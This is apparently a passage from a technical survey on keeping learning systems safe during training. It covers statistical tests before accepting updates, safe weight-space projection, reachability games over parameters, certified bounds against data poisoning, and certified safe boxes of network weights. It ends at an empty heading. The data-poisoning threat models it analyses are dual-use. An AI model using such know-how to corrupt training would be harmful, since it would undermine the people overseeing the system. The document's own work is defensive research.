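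During the global search, θ can be unsafe, but the algorithm protects the physical state by using the backup policy as an action filter. This doesn't help when harm is immediate, as in one of Sui and colleagues' applications, where a badly chosen electrical stimulus to the spinal cord causes pain.

### Testing an update before accepting it

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) makes no assumption about how smoothly safety varies with θ. The learner uses a fifth of its data to choose one candidate policy and the rest to test it. From the test data, it computes a bound that the candidate's expected reward exceeds with probability 1 − δ. If the bound is above the user's baseline, the candidate replaces the current policy. Otherwise the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". The data can come from earlier policies, reweighted as in Mestres and colleagues'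 method, so the candidate can be tested without being run.

*Seldonian* algorithms extend this to any measurable requirement. The user supplies a function g that is at most zero for acceptable solutions, and the algorithm has to satisfy

Pr(g(θ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

for the θ it returns, with "No Solution Found" counting as acceptable.

Suppose that a run either fails or succeeds, that the limit is a 5% failure rate, and that a candidate fails in 10 of 1,000 simulated test runs. By Hoeffding's inequality, an upper bound with 95% confidence is

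0.01 + √(ln(1/0.05)/(2 × 1,000)) = 0.049

The candidate passes the test. With 20 failures, the bound would be 0.059 and the candidate would not pass, even though its true failure rate would probably be near 2%.

Student's t-test gives a much tighter bound for the first candidate, about 1.5%, but it assumes that the average is normally distributed, which is a poor assumption when failures are rare. Suppose the limit is 1% and the learner has only 100 test runs. A policy that fails 2% of the time has a 13% chance of completing all 100 runs without a failure. The results then show no variation, so the t-test gives an upper bound of zero and the learner accepts the policy. The error rate is therefore 13%, although the user asked for 5%.

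Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that depend on such approximations "semi-safe". In a simulated task where a car must climb out of a valley, their rigorous bound produced a safe improvement from 900 runs, or 400 with cross-validation. A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, needed as few as 50. The measured error rate was below 0.6% with every bound, and the permitted rate was 5%. In an insulin-dosing example in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), the algorithm sometimes changed the doctor's settings after one month of data and almost always did after six.

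The number of parameters doesn't appear in these bounds, so the test works for networks of any size. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the test to three language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They trained each model to be helpful under a deliberately pessimistic limit on harm, then used a t-test on its answers to held-out prompts. A separate model, trained on human judgements of which answers are more harmful, scored the answers. The guarantee covers only the average of these scores, so it can hold even if the scoring model makes mistakes or a few answers are very harmful.

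### What repeated testing does to the error rate

If a learner tests two candidates on the same data and each test has an error rate of δ, the chance of accepting an unsafe one can be as high as 2δ. Over k updates, it can be as high as kδ. Thomas and colleagues originally printed 2δ for any number of updates, and Thomas (2017) corrected this in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. At δ = 0.05, the bound reaches 100% after 20 updates. If all 20 candidates were just over the safety limit and the tests were independent, the chance of accepting at least one would be 64%.

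To keep the total error at 5%, the learner can divide it equally among the updates. For a candidate that fails 1% of its test runs, with a limit of 5%, Hoeffding's inequality then requires:

| Updates | Error allowed per test | Runs per test | Runs in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 940 | 940 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 1,870 | 37,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 3,100 | 3.1 million |

The number of episodes per test rises slowly. It is far below the hundreds of thousands per update that the robust safe gradient flow needed, because the gap between failure rates of 1% and 5% is wide. A candidate that fails 4% of its runs would need 16 times as many episodes as one that fails 1%.

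A 5% error rate also doesn't mean that 95% of accepted policies are safe. Suppose 90 of 100 candidates are slightly unsafe and 10 are clearly safe. The tests may pass four or five of the unsafe ones along with the 10 safe ones, so almost a third of the accepted policies could be unsafe. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) addresses this by testing several candidates together and controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of errors among those that pass.

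Reusing test data adds a subtler problem, because the learner may favour policies that happen to do well on that data. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) studies this for language models that rewrite their own prompts. The weights stay fixed, but the theorems apply to any update. The paper proves that one test set can serve many decisions if the learner finds out only whether each candidate passed. By its bound, about 25,000 test cases are enough for 1,000 decisions with at most ten acceptances and an accuracy of 0.04. Drawing new cases for every decision would take more than three million. Reuse doesn't save computing time, since every candidate must still be tested on all 25,000 cases.

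Small losses can also add up when the learner compares each update only with the previous version. If each update can lower the score on a type of task by up to 5 percentage points, ten updates can lower it by 50. In Hamm and Zhang's simulations with strongly conflicting tasks, some task fell more than 20 points below its starting level in 20–58% of runs that used this kind of check. Comparing with the starting level instead reduced this to under 1%. They also ran a real prompt-editing loop with a small language model. When the loop checked only the average score, 13 of 30 runs had such a loss at some point, but none of the final prompts still showed it, so a safety test of the finished system would have missed all 13.

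### Correcting an update without a gradient

A test can only accept or reject an update. Cao, Borrelli and Joa (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, look for a safe update close to the rejected one. Their method, SCPO, starts from a backup controller π_safe that is safe but not very good, and adds a neural network to it:

u = π_safe(x) + φ_θ(x)

The network's last layer starts with all its weights at zero, so the first policy is identical to the backup. This gives the learner a safe θ without training a network to imitate the backup. The backup acts alone very close to the goal.

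SCPO measures safety by g(θ), which has to be at most zero (so g corresponds to −h). At each iteration, it computes an ordinary gradient step, runs the resulting policy to measure g, and adds the step and the result to a bank of recent trials. Let the banked updates be Δ₁ to Δₘ, with results g₁ to gₘ. Among the combinations Δ = ΣξᵢΔᵢ, SCPO chooses the one nearest to the gradient step that satisfies

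(1 − Σξᵢ)g(θ) + Σξᵢgᵢ + (ℓ/2)(‖Δ‖² + Σ|ξᵢ|‖Δᵢ‖²) ≤ 0

The first two terms estimate the new policy's safety from the measured values. The last term allows for curvature, as the quadratic term in the barrier condition did. The smoothness constant ℓ bounds the curvature of g within a trust region, and each safety requirement has its own ℓ. The problem is convex and has only m unknowns, however many weights the network has.

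In the scalar example, suppose the gain is 2.0, where g = −0.17, and the gradient step would take it to 2.3. A trial at 2.3 gives g = 0.40. With the correct constant, ℓ = 2, the condition allows a quarter of the step, so the gain moves to 2.07, below the limit of 2.1.

The proof that training stays safe is by induction. If the current policy is safe, leaving it unchanged satisfies the condition, so the problem always has a solution. If ℓ is large enough, any solution gives another safe policy, and the argument repeats. The first policy is the backup, which is safe, so all later ones are too. A line search also keeps the loss from rising. Learning can stall, though, because SCPO only recombines stored updates and can't generate a new direction when no combination is both safe and useful.

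For control problems, the safety requirement is that the backup's Lyapunov function must fall at every step by at least a fixed share of the decrease the backup guarantees. Because the same function covers every policy, the learner could change θ even in the middle of a run.

Cao and colleagues tested SCPO with training signals that push towards unsafe behaviour. In the first test, they trained a network to fit the curve sin x + sin 3x + sin 7x, which peaks at about 1.95. The network's output had to stay between −1.4 and 1.4 for all inputs from −3 to 3, and the safety check covered 64 evenly spaced inputs. The network followed the curve where this was safe and levelled off at the limit, with no violation. A network trained with a penalty instead exceeded the limit, even though the penalty method could use the constraint's gradient.

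The second test used a double integrator, a point mass controlled only through its acceleration. Position and velocity had to stay within ±15 and acceleration within ±1. The policy learned to imitate a "malicious" expert that reacts too strongly and adds a fixed random error in each state. This expert fails to bring the mass safely to rest from a substantial part of the state space. After 16 epochs, the policy had moved towards the expert's behaviour but still succeeded from the states where the backup did.

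### What the SCPO guarantee depends on

Nobody knows ℓ for a neural network. Cao and colleagues start from the largest slope observed between sampled updates, although the theorem needs a bound on curvature. They run each new policy before accepting it, and if it is unsafe, they increase ℓ by a fixed factor and solve the problem again. This check probably matters more for safety than the constants do. If ℓ is too small, they waste trials, but they won't accept an unsafe policy unless the check fails to detect that the policy is unsafe.

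SCPO's check covers a chosen set of safety-critical scenarios, which Cao and colleagues describe as a practical substitute for exhaustive verification. In the curve-fitting test, the 64 inputs are about 0.1 apart, so a network as steep as the target curve at its steepest could exceed the limit by 0.5 between two of them. In an earlier version of the double-integrator test, the check used a 50-by-50 grid of states about 0.6 apart. If 64 scenarios were drawn at random, passing all of them would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 4.6%. But this holds only if the policy is chosen independently of those scenarios, and SCPO uses the same scenarios to choose every update.

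SCPO also has to run policies that may be unsafe. In the scalar example, it had to try a gain of 2.3, where the state flips sign and grows by 10% at every step, before it could compute the safe step to 2.07. The induction proof covers the policies SCPO accepts, but not the uncorrected gradient step it tries at every iteration. On a real machine, it would need to monitor these trials and switch to the backup in time, as GoSafe does. Otherwise the trials should be run in a simulator, where an error in the simulated dynamics can make an unsafe policy pass every check.

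## Can the parameters that training might reach be computed in advance?

The methods so far let the learner refuse an unsafe update, and a learner that can always refuse doesn't need to look more than one step ahead. But a learner that has to keep up with a changing system must accept most of each update, and a weak corrective force, such as the leakage term in adaptive control, can undo only part of a large one. A gain can then be safe now but bound to become unsafe a few updates later, like the car that is ten centimetres from the wall and can't brake in time. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is used to find such points in advance.

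### Safety as a game

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability treats safety as a game between two players. One chooses the control u to keep the system safe, and the other chooses the disturbance d to make it fail. Let h(x) be the safety margin at state x. For a game that lasts from time t to time T, Li, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation*, define a value that amounts to

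V(x, t) = min_d max_u min_s h(x(s)), with s running from t to T

V is the smallest margin the system will have at any moment if both players do their best. The states with V ≥ 0 form the viable set for that period. At the moment described above, the car's distance from the wall, h, is 0.1 metres. If the car can only brake, it needs 1.125 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second, so V is about −1.03.

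Computing V from the definition would mean trying every pair of strategies. Instead, one solves an equation backwards from the end of the game, where V(x, T) = h(x):

min{∂V/∂t + H(x, ∇V), h(x) − V} = 0, where H(x, p) = max_u min_d pᵀf(x, u, d)

H is the rate at which the motion changes V when both players choose their best inputs. The second term keeps V from exceeding the current margin. Where V is below the current margin, the worst moment is still to come, and the first term keeps V constant along the path until then. The solution also gives a controller, since the u that attains the maximum in H is the safest input at that state. The equation assumes the Isaacs condition, which is that the result is the same whichever player chooses first.

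### The version for learning

In learning, the adversary chooses the data, which determine the gradient step d, and the learner chooses the correction v:

θ⁺ = θ + d + v

Training moves in steps, so the equation becomes a recursion. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, use one for physical systems in which the controller chooses first. A learner usually computes the gradient before correcting it, so here the data come first. With V₀ = h, the value with n + 1 updates to go is

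Vₙ₊₁(θ) = min{h(θ), min_d max_v Vₙ(θ + d + v)}

In the scalar example, the safe gains run from 0.3 to 2.1. Suppose that the data can move k by up to 0.05 per update and that the correction can undo up to 0.03. The worst data always push k away from 1.2, the best correction always pushes it back, and k moves outward by 0.02 per update. The recursion then has the solution

Vₙ(k) = 0.81 − (|k − 1.2| + 0.02n)²

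| Updates | Gains from which the learner can stay safe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.5 to 1.9 |
| 30 | 0.9 to 1.5 |
| 45 | 1.2 only |
| 46 | None |

A gain of 0.4 is safe, with a margin of 0.17, but it can stay safe for only five updates on the worst data. If the correction can undo the full 0.05, no gain moves outward, and every gain from 0.3 to 2.1 is viable for any number of updates.

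The order of play matters in this example. A learner that had to choose its correction before seeing the gradient could survive at most 43 updates, because near the end the viable interval becomes narrower than the range over which the data can move k.

The game also assumes an opponent, which makes the analysis far too pessimistic for ordinary sampling noise. If each batch instead pushed k up or down by 0.05 at random, the chance of losing a gain of 1.2 within 46 updates would be one in 35 trillion, because all 46 pushes would have to go the same way. The analysis suits cases where somebody may have tampered with the data, or where the world can drift in one direction for a long time.

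### The cost of dimension

The standard method stores V on a grid. At 100 points per axis, a single time step of a six-dimensional problem needs four terabytes (10¹² points of four bytes each), and a seventh dimension would multiply this by 100. A controller with two gains needs only 10,000 points, so the learning version is feasible today for small controllers if the designer can compute h at every point and bound the effect of the data. A policy with 160,000 weights would need a grid whose number of points is 1 followed by 320,000 zeros.

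Neural solvers replace the grid with a network that takes a state and a time and returns an estimate of V. Training reduces the amount by which the network violates the equation at randomly sampled states. Li and colleagues tested such a solver on games with 2 to 50 dimensions. In two dimensions, where a grid solution was available, the solver's volume for the unsafe region differed from the grid's by 0.11%. One of their larger tests consists of independent copies of the two-dimensional game, so its exact value is the smallest of the two-dimensional values. Success on that test is weaker evidence about problems in which all the dimensions interact.

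Feng and colleagues worked with up to 80 dimensions. They also trained a safety filter for a racing car from inputs with more than 16,000 dimensions, and it worked on a physical model car. Those inputs describe what the car observes, but its motion can be described with far fewer numbers. Nobody knows how to find a similarly compact description of a weight vector in general.

These solvers make larger problems practical, but they lose the certainty that a fine grid provides. A network can satisfy the equation at every sampled state and still be wrong between them. Part of the proof in *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2024) shows that some network can approximate the true value function to any desired accuracy on a bounded region, but this doesn't establish how accurate a particular trained network is.

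Feng and colleagues find the best control by testing the two extreme values of each input separately, so they need two evaluations per control input at every sampled state. Applying this to learning, with one correction for each of 160,000 weights, would take 320,000 evaluations per sampled θ, and the network being evaluated would have to take all the weights as input. The solver also needs h(θ) at every sample, and computing that may require running the policy.

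No published work seems to have solved this game for a neural network's own parameters. Existing work that combines Hamilton-Jacobi reachability with learning protects the states of physical systems. The 14 works that Ganai and colleagues classify in their survey deal with robots, vehicles and other controlled systems, with up to 112 state dimensions (two of the works also use camera images). They name adapting the method to systems that keep learning as an open challenge, but the aim is still to keep the physical system safe. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) comes closer in that it changes how networks are trained to make their reachable sets smaller, but those sets contain the positions of pushed objects and quadrotors, not network parameters.

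### Bounding every result of training

A simpler calculation does work on parameters. It leaves out the correction and finds only where the data could take θ. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, describe training as a non-linear dynamical system and compute a set containing every parameter vector it could produce if somebody altered part of the data. Any property that holds throughout this set holds for the trained model, whatever the alteration.

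The calculation assumes fixed initial weights, a fixed order of the examples and fixed settings such as the learning rate. The adversary may affect up to n examples in one of three ways: changing their inputs and labels by limited amounts, removing them, or replacing them with anything. To keep the calculation manageable, the method allows n changes in every batch, which is more than the adversary could make if the limit applied to the whole dataset. The resulting set contains every reachable θ but may also include values that training can't reach.

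The cheapest version keeps a lower and an upper bound for each weight. One update takes four steps:

1. Pass the ranges of weights and inputs through the network's layers to get a range for each output. This is interval bound propagation.
2. Pass these ranges back through the network to get a range for each example's gradient.
3. Combine the examples into a range for the average gradient. If the adversary can replace n examples, clip every entry of every gradient to between −κ and κ. For the upper bound, drop the n smallest entries, add nκ and divide by the batch size.
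4. Subtract the learning rate times the largest possible gradient from the lower bound of the weight, and the learning rate times the smallest possible gradient from the upper bound.

Suppose training fits the gain k to ten examples, five with a target of 1.1 and five with a target of 1.3. The loss is half the squared difference between k and the target, so each example's gradient is k minus its target. Training starts at k = 0.7 with a learning rate of 0.1 and κ = 1, and the adversary can replace one example per update. Five gradients are −0.4 and five are −0.6. Dropping one −0.6 leaves a sum of −4.4, and adding 1 and dividing by ten gives an upper bound of −0.34 on the average gradient. The lower bound is −0.56. After one update, k is between 0.734 and 0.756. Without tampering, it would be 0.75.

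These bounds are exact after one update. After 20 updates, the computed interval for k is 0.56 to 1.69, while the true range is 1.02 to 1.23. After 25, the computed interval extends below 0.3, so the method can no longer certify that k is safe, even though the adversary could never push k above 1.33 or below its starting point.

### Why the bounds widen

The interval method goes wrong in the fourth step. In real training, a high k has a high gradient, which lowers it, and a low k has a low gradient, which raises it, so each update brings different starting points closer together. The interval method does not track which gradient belongs to which k. It pairs the lowest k with the gradient of the highest, and the highest k with the gradient of the lowest, so the two ends move apart. In the example, real training multiplies an existing gap by 0.91 at every update, but the method multiplies it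 by 1.09. In both cases, the altered example adds another 0.022 to the gap.

The bounds loosen further when there are many weights. The method picks the n worst examples separately for each weight, although a real adversary would have to choose the same n for all of them. Ranges also widen as they pass through the layers. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, note that such bounds tend to weaken exponentially with depth. They adapt CROWN, a method that bounds the network's outputs with linear functions of its inputs. CROWN gives tighter bounds for deeper networks, but plain intervals can be tighter for shallow, wide ones, so they compute both and keep the tighter bound.

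Clipping limits how fast the intervals can grow because it keeps every average gradient between −κ and κ. An interval can therefore widen by at most 2κ times the learning rate per update, even if the adversary replaces every example. Decreasing the learning rate during training slows the growth further. Larger batches reduce the influence of the altered examples, but they only delay the exponential phase. Raising the batch size from 10 to 1,000 extends the certificate in the example from 24 updates to 70. The most direct way to limit the growth is to train for fewer updates.

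### Polytopes and exact bounds

Unlike a box of separate intervals, a polytope can represent two weights rising and falling together, because each of its flat sides limits a linear combination of the weights. Finding each side requires solving an optimisation problem.

The most precise version represents the whole training run as a *mixed-integer program*, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Variables equal to 0 or 1 indicate which examples the adversary changed and which neurons are active, and quadratic constraints describe every forward pass, backward pass and update. Maximising and minimising each weight gives its exact range. Relaxing the constraints to linear ones makes the problem easier to solve but loosens the bounds.

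Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues compared the versions on a classifier with ten parameters, trained for 14 updates on 128 points in the plane. The adversary could flip one label.

| Method | Sum of interval widths | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 339.7 | 2.2 s |
| Linear relaxation of the whole run | 207.7 | 157 s |
| Mixed-integer, one update at a time | 198.5 | 290 s |
| Mixed-integer, whole run | 15.3 | 3,240 s |

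They also trained a model for every possible label flip, and each whole-run bound was reached by at least one of them. Most of the excess width comes from putting the result of each update into a box before the next update. The third row shows that this leaves the bounds 13 times too wide even when the calculation for each update is exact.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) adds the final test to the same program, which also removes the box at the end. Solving the program then finds the most damaging attack and proves that no other is worse. The paper demonstrates this for small linear models. Such problems are NP-hard in general, so exact bounds for large networks seem unlikely.

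### What the method has certified

For larger models, only the interval version is practical. It usually less than doubles the training time. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues report four tests against data poisoning:

| Task | Trained part | Largest batch | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household power use | Small networks, most with one hidden layer of 50 neurons | 10,000 | 1 |
| Handwritten digits | Linear model with 32 inputs | 60,000 | 3 |
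| Retinal scans | Final dense layer of a pre-trained network | 6,000 | 2 |
| Steering angle from camera images | Dense layers of a pre-trained network | 10,000 | 2 |

In the power-use task, the bound on the error was still informative when the adversary could slightly alter every record. In the retinal task, the network learned to recognise a type of abnormality missing from its earlier training. About 600 of the 3,000 new scans in each batch could have the wrong label before the certified accuracy fell to the original network's accuracy. In the steering task, the certified error worsened as the number of altered labels grew, and the rate depended strongly on how much each label could change.

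The digits task had the only direct comparison with other certified defences. Deep partition aggregation, which trains 3,000 models on separate parts of the data and lets them vote, gave stronger guarantees at every attack size, but it took about 20 hours, while the interval method took a few seconds. The interval method beat randomised smoothing, the other defence, only when few labels were flipped. The digits model trained for only three updates, since every batch contained the whole dataset.

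There is less evidence on *unlearning*, the removal of somebody's data from a trained model. If a prediction stays the same for every θ that training could reach with up to n examples removed, retraining without those examples would not change it. A provider could keep serving that prediction while deletion requests were waiting. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues show this only for a classifier of 3,000 two-dimensional points, where removing data gave tighter bounds than changing or replacing it.

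For privacy, the certificate reduces the random noise needed to hide each person's influence on a prediction. Without a certificate, the noise must be large enough to cover the case where one person's data flips the answer. If replacing any m examples provably leaves the prediction unchanged, the noise can be multiplied by e^(−βm), where β depends on the strength of the privacy guarantee. With β = 1/3 and m = 15, the noise is about 150 times smaller. On film reviews encoded by the language model GPT-2, this kept accuracy close to its noise-free level under privacy guarantees up to ten times stricter. The certificate doesn't help near the decision boundary, where replacing a single example might flip the answer. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) point out in *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning* that these bounds apply only to private predictions in classification.

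The method has since been used with newer language models. In *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026) use it to bound how much worse a model will do on new data than on its training data. They trained classifiers to detect hate speech from the outputs of Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. The reachable set covers only the classifier's weights, since the language model doesn't change. The bounds loosened with depth and longer training, and tightened with smaller clipping values.

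All these certificates assume that most of the training data are known and don't depend on θ. This is reasonable for a fixed dataset, but an agent that learns by acting collects its own data. If one update changes its policy, all the data it collects afterwards may change, not just n examples per batch. A reachable set for such an agent would also have to cover everything the environment might do in response, and neither the interval method nor the exact one models the environment.

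## Can a region of safe parameters be certified before any update?

The bounds in the last section don't cover an agent that collects its own data. A certified region can, because the designer proves before any training that every θ in the region meets the requirement. The learner may then train on any data with any algorithm, provided that it moves each updated θ back into the region before using it. Poisoned data can't make the learner break the old requirement, though it can still make the learner bad at its new task.

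For example, the safe weights of the two-weight network u = −w₁w₂x form two separate pieces. A box inside one of the pieces is a much simpler region. If both weights are between 0.55 and 1.44, the gain w₁w₂ is between 0.3025 and 2.07, so every network in the box is safe. If an update proposes the weights (2, 0.5), moving each weight to the nearest end of its range gives (1.44, 0.55), with a gain of 0.79. The proposed weights were also safe, with a gain of 1, so a box excludes some good policies in return for simplicity.

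This kind of projection, called clipping, makes the box forward invariant under every update rule, and the certificate shows that the box is safe. *SafeAdapt* (2026) builds such regions for reinforcement learning, but most work so far concerns classifiers, where the requirement is a minimum accuracy on an earlier task.

### Passing ranges of weights through a network

The product of two weights is easy to bound, but a real network requires interval bound propagation, which the last section applied to whole training runs. Take a neuron with an input of 2, a weight between 0.9 and 1.1 and a bias between −0.1 and 0.1. Its output is at least 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.7 and at most 1.1 × 2 + 0.1 = 2.3. If the next neuron multiplies this by another weight between 0.9 and 1.1, the range widens to between 1.53 and 2.53. When some of the numbers can be negative, the method multiplies all four pairs of end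 points and keeps the smallest and largest products.

For a classifier, the last layer gives a range of possible scores for each class. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is higher than the highest possible score of every other class, every network in the box classifies that example correctly. The share of examples that meet this condition is a guaranteed minimum accuracy for every network in the box.

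The guarantee can be far too pessimistic. Suppose a second output neuron multiplies the same hidden value, between 1.7 and 2.3, by a weight between 0.5 and 0.7. Its range is 0.85 to 1.61, which overlaps with the first output's range of 1.53 to 2.53, so the check fails. Yet the first output is always larger, because both neurons multiply the same hidden value and the first neuron's weight is at least 0.9, while the second's is at most 0.7. The method misses this because it computes each range separately, as if the hidden value could differ between the two neurons.

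It also uses a separate worst case for each example. Suppose a bias can range from −0.5 to 0.5, and one example is classified correctly only when the bias is above −0.3, and another only when it is below 0.3. Every bias in the range gets at least one example right, so the true minimum accuracy is 50%, but the certified minimum is zero because each example is misclassified somewhere in the range.

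Computing an exact answer is infeasible for all but small networks. Finding the worst θ in a box amounts to training a network to fail, and *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) attributes the difficulty of such problems to the products of weights and activations. Checking a network with ReLU activations is already co-NP-complete when the weights are fixed and only the inputs vary. When the weights vary too, the general problem is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial formula holds for all real numbers.

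Sampling avoids the worst-case calculation but gives a weaker guarantee. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for making models forget data, adds random noise to the weights and measures performance many times. This gives a bound that holds with high probability for weights drawn at random around a slightly shifted centre. A training update isn't a random draw, so it could produce weights for which the bound fails.

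### Safe sets of weights in Bayesian networks

The idea of certifying whole sets of weights comes from Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over weights instead of a single θ. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) defines the maximal safe set of weights as all weights for which every input in a given set leads to an acceptable output. The probability that the network is safe is the probability that its weights fall in this set. The paper's algorithm draws weights at random, puts a box around each draw and keeps the boxes that pass an interval check. The total probability of these boxes is a lower bound on the probability of safety.

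One test used a network with 512 hidden neurons that warns aircraft of collisions. Interval bounds took 136 seconds to prove that, with a probability of at least 97.4%, the network always advises a descent in certain situations. Linear bounds raised this to 98.0% but took 723 seconds. On handwritten digits, the method gave useful bounds for networks with almost a million parameters, though for two-layer networks it allowed each pixel to change by only 0.001. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) adds boxes of provably unsafe weights, which also give an upper bound on the probability that the network is safe.

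These certificates cover a network's outputs, not the behaviour of a system it controls. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues extend the idea to control policies in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021). For a given box of weights, they look for a set of physical states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the system can't leave under any weights in the box. Because the weights may change within the box at every time step, the certificate also covers a learner that updates its policy in the middle of a run, unlike the separate stability proofs for the matrices K and K′.

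A neural network represents the set of states. A solver searches for counterexamples, and the network trains on them until the solver finds no more. The policies had 16 hidden neurons, and the systems had two or three state dimensions. With the best version of the method, the certified boxes extended between 0.5 and 2 standard deviations of the weight distribution in each direction, and certifying each one took between 40 seconds and 15 minutes.

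Lechner and colleagues also sketch a learning algorithm that certifies a box around the current weights, takes a gradient step, projects the result into the box and repeats. The box moves with the policy, so the learner isn't confined to one region, but each update needs a new certificate. At the speeds above, 1,000 updates would take between 11 hours and 10 days.

### One box for all later training

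*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) uses one box for many updates. Its algorithm, InterContiNet, is designed to prevent catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network learns something new. After each task, it computes a box of weights within which the network keeps a chosen share of its accuracy on that task. All later training stays inside this box, and so does the box for the next task.

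Each weight has a centre and a radius. Training on a new task moves the centre according to

W = W* + ε* tanh μ

where W* and ε* are the centre and radius left over from the previous task. As with the tanh formula for the scalar gain, no value of μ can take the weight out of its range, so the algorithm doesn't need to clip. It then fixes the centres, makes the radii as wide as the old box allows, and shrinks them until the guaranteed accuracy is high enough. If the network reaches 95.3% on its first task and the user wants to keep 95% of this, its accuracy on that task's training data should never fall below about 90.5%.

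The tests split a set of images into five tasks with two classes each and use three settings. In the *task-incremental* setting, the network is given the task each image belongs to. In the *domain-incremental* setting, it isn't given the task, but every task uses the same two labels. In the *class-incremental* setting, it must choose among all ten classes. The table gives the average accuracy over all five tasks after training on the last one. The other methods discourage forgetting but provide no guarantees.

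| Setting | Handwritten digits: InterContiNet | Best other method | CIFAR-10 photographs: InterContiNet | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | 98.9% | 97.0% | 72.6% | 93.0% |
| Domain-incremental | 77.8% | 84.4% | 69.5% | 77.0% |
| Class-incremental | 40.7% | 49.4% | 19.1% | 17.4% |

The guaranteed share of accuracy was 80–90% for the digits but only 10% for the photographs. A guarantee that low is worthless, because guessing between two classes is right half the time. Real accuracy can be much higher than the guarantee. In a test on images of clothing, accuracy on the first task stayed above 90% even with a guaranteed share of 5%, so the certificate explains little of what the network remembered.

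InterContiNet also excludes batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales activations using running averages, because Wołczyk and colleagues found no way to bound those averages in advance.

### Finding the largest safe box

InterContiNet begins with a box that may be unsafe and shrinks it until it passes. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, look for the largest region that passes. They call a connected region T that contains the current θ a *locally invariant domain* if

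E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T

Here φ measures how badly the model with parameters θ′ does on an input x whose correct answer is y, E is the average over the inputs of the original task, and δ is the limit. In the experiments, φ is one minus the accuracy. If the current θ meets the requirement, the single point θ is already such a region, but it allows no learning. Enlarging a region never raises the lowest loss it allows on the next task, so the method maximises the region's size |T|.

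Searching over all possible shapes is intractable. With a box, the problem becomes

maximise |T| subject to (1/N) Σᵢ φ̄(T, xᵢ, yᵢ) ≤ δ

where φ̄ is the upper bound from interval propagation, computed on N examples. Any box that satisfies this condition meets the requirement on those examples, although a larger safe box may exist. The bound costs at most about four times as much as running the network normally, and it has a gradient with respect to both ends of every weight's range.

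To solve the problem, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues combine the size and the constraint in one function:

|T| + λ(δ − (1/N) Σᵢ φ̄(T, xᵢ, yᵢ))

The algorithm alternates between two steps. A *primal* step changes the box to increase this function. A *dual* step raises the weight λ if the box breaks the limit and lowers it if there is room to spare. (The paper's printed formulas for both steps have the opposite signs, apparently by mistake.)

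In the scalar example, let the box be the interval 1.2 ± r. Its width is 2r, and the smallest safety margin in it is 0.81 − r², so the function is 2r + λ(0.81 − r²). For a fixed λ, r = 1/λ maximizes this function. With λ = 0.5, r is 2, which makes the box unsafe, so λ rises. With λ = 2, r is 0.5, which is safe but smaller than necessary, so λ falls. The values converge to λ ≈ 1.11 and r = 0.9, which gives the full safe interval from 0.3 to 2.1.

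Accuracy changes in jumps as the weights change, so it has no useful gradient. The optimiser instead uses the average probability that the network gives to the correct class. A final check computes the guaranteed accuracy of the finished box. If the optimisation goes badly, the box may be small or fail the check, but the certificate is still valid for any box that passes.

After that, each update needs almost no extra computation. The learner compares each weight with the two ends of its range and clips it if necessary, whereas the barrier methods described earlier have to solve a new optimisation problem at every step. Anyone who has the box can check an updated model in the same way, without data or running the model. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say that US Food and Drug Administration guidelines allow pre-planned updates to models in medical devices only if the maker can show in advance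 that the updates are safe. They also suggest that a company could let customers fine-tune its model within a certified region. A customer who trained the model without clipping would lose the guarantee.

### Shrinking room over successive tasks

After the model learns a second task, it may have to preserve both. The learner computes a box for the second task and keeps only the part that also lies in the first box. Boxes are easy to intersect, because each parameter's shared range runs from the higher of the two lower bounds to the lower of the two upper bounds.

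Suppose the first task allows a weight in the range 0.55–1.44. Training on the second task moves the weight to 1.3, and the box for that task allows 0.9–1.7, so the intersection is 0.9–1.44. If a third task allows 1.2–1.6, the intersection narrows to 1.2–1.44, about a quarter of the original width. The current θ stays inside the intersection as long as it meets the newest requirement, so the model remains safe, but the range left for later updates can only shrink.

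The learner can avoid this by keeping some data from earlier tasks and using it to compute a new box around the current θ that satisfies all the requirements. This box may extend beyond the old ones.

### What a sample can certify

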